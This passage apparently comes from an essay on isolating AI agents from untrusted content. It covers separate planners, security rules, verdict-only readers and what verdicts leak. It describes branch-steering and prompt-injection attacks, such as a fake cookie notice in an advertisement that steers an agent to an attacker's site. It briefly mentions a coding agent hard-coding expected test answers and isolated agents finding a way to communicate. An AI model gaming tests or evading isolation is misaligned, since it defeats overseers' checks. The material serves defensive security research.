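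The comparison is somewhat unfair to the separated version, since the ordinary agent might not have completed all 109 tasks a second time. But the count of 62 favors it, because reaching that count requires someone to tell which of the five attempts succeeded. A much smaller model, UI-TARS, lost less from separation, completing 60 of 339 tasks on its own and 51 on the first attempt with a separate planner.

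Security rules about data can also make a system complete fewer tasks. *SPA* (2026) describes another design in which the system plans before it reads. Turning on its rules for untrusted data reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29% and stopped only four more attacks, which were all that had still succeeded without the rules. About half of all runs stopped at a check, typically because the plan would have passed untrusted data to a tool that accepted only trusted data.

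The separated reading model also has more influence than it might seem to, because its reports determine which branch of the plan the software follows. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a routine step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site, even though the attacker had not added any instruction to the plan.

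In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) found that these attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against a system with a separate planner, compared with 94.4% against an ordinary agent. The researchers stopped all the attacks by limiting in advance which sites, tools and values each branch could use. With these limits, the system still performed 97% as well as the original separate-planner system on tasks without attacks.

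### What a verdict gives away

The same approach could work for hazardous material in general. A copy of the model would read the material in a separate context and return only a verdict. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage et al., 2025) proposes systems of this kind for people who don't trust each other with their data. Two people could find out who is richer by each telling their wealth to a model that can answer only "first" or "second". A landlord could have a model check each day's camera recordings of a rented business and report only whether there was serious damage. The model must keep nothing afterward, and users must be able to verify the model, the prompt and the limits on its output. The hardware that lets negotiators prove they have deleted a deal could provide some of this assurance.

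The limits on output are essential because, as Duddu and He (2026) found in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, a model inside isolated hardware could still reveal sensitive material in its answers. They trained the model to resist this and added a monitor that rewrites suspicious output. A yes-or-no answer is safer, since a single bit cannot contain a password or a vivid description of wine.

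Many such answers can together reveal the hidden fact, however. In the example of the two rich people, each sum is a whole number with 32 binary digits. If one of them could repeat the comparison, entering a different sum each time, they could halve the remaining range with each answer and learn the other person's exact wealth in 32 questions. The system therefore has to limit the number of questions as well as the length of the answers.

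Returning only a verdict is most useful when the harm comes from details that the decision doesn't require. For example, a separate program or another copy of a coding agent could run the agent's tests and report only whether its code passed. The agent would lose useful feedback, but writing a special case for an expected answer it had never seen would be much harder.

When the harm comes from responding to a fact, a verdict based on that fact can cause all of the harm, even if the agent receiving the verdict never learns the fact. Suppose an AI driver in a game of chicken has a copy watch the rival and return only "swerve" or "go straight". The rival throws out the steering wheel, the copy returns "swerve", and the driver swerves without knowing why. The rival gets 1 and the driver gets −1, just as if the driver had watched for itself. The rival's move works whichever copy knows about the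 steering wheel, as long as the car responds to it. Similarly, an extortionist still gets the money if a copy reads the threat and returns only "pay", and a copy that reads the result of a test for Huntington's disease conveys all the bad news by returning "yes".

The three-context method avoids this problem because its final answer does not depend on the fact it withholds. The system gives in equally often whether the threat is harmful or harmless, so the threatener has nothing to exploit. The same protection in the game of chicken would require the operator to make the copy's verdict independent of the rival's commitment, which would carry the same risks as the blindfold.

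The copy that reads the material can also be affected by it. An arbitrary number might distort its estimate, hostile text might deceive it, or repeated rejection might put it into functional distress and change its judgment. The deciding model receives only a one-word verdict, so it could not tell that anything had gone wrong. The operator could ask several fresh copies, but they share weights and might all make the same mistake. If models can suffer, the arrangement transfers the suffering to the copy instead of preventing it.

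Isolation can also fail. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate.
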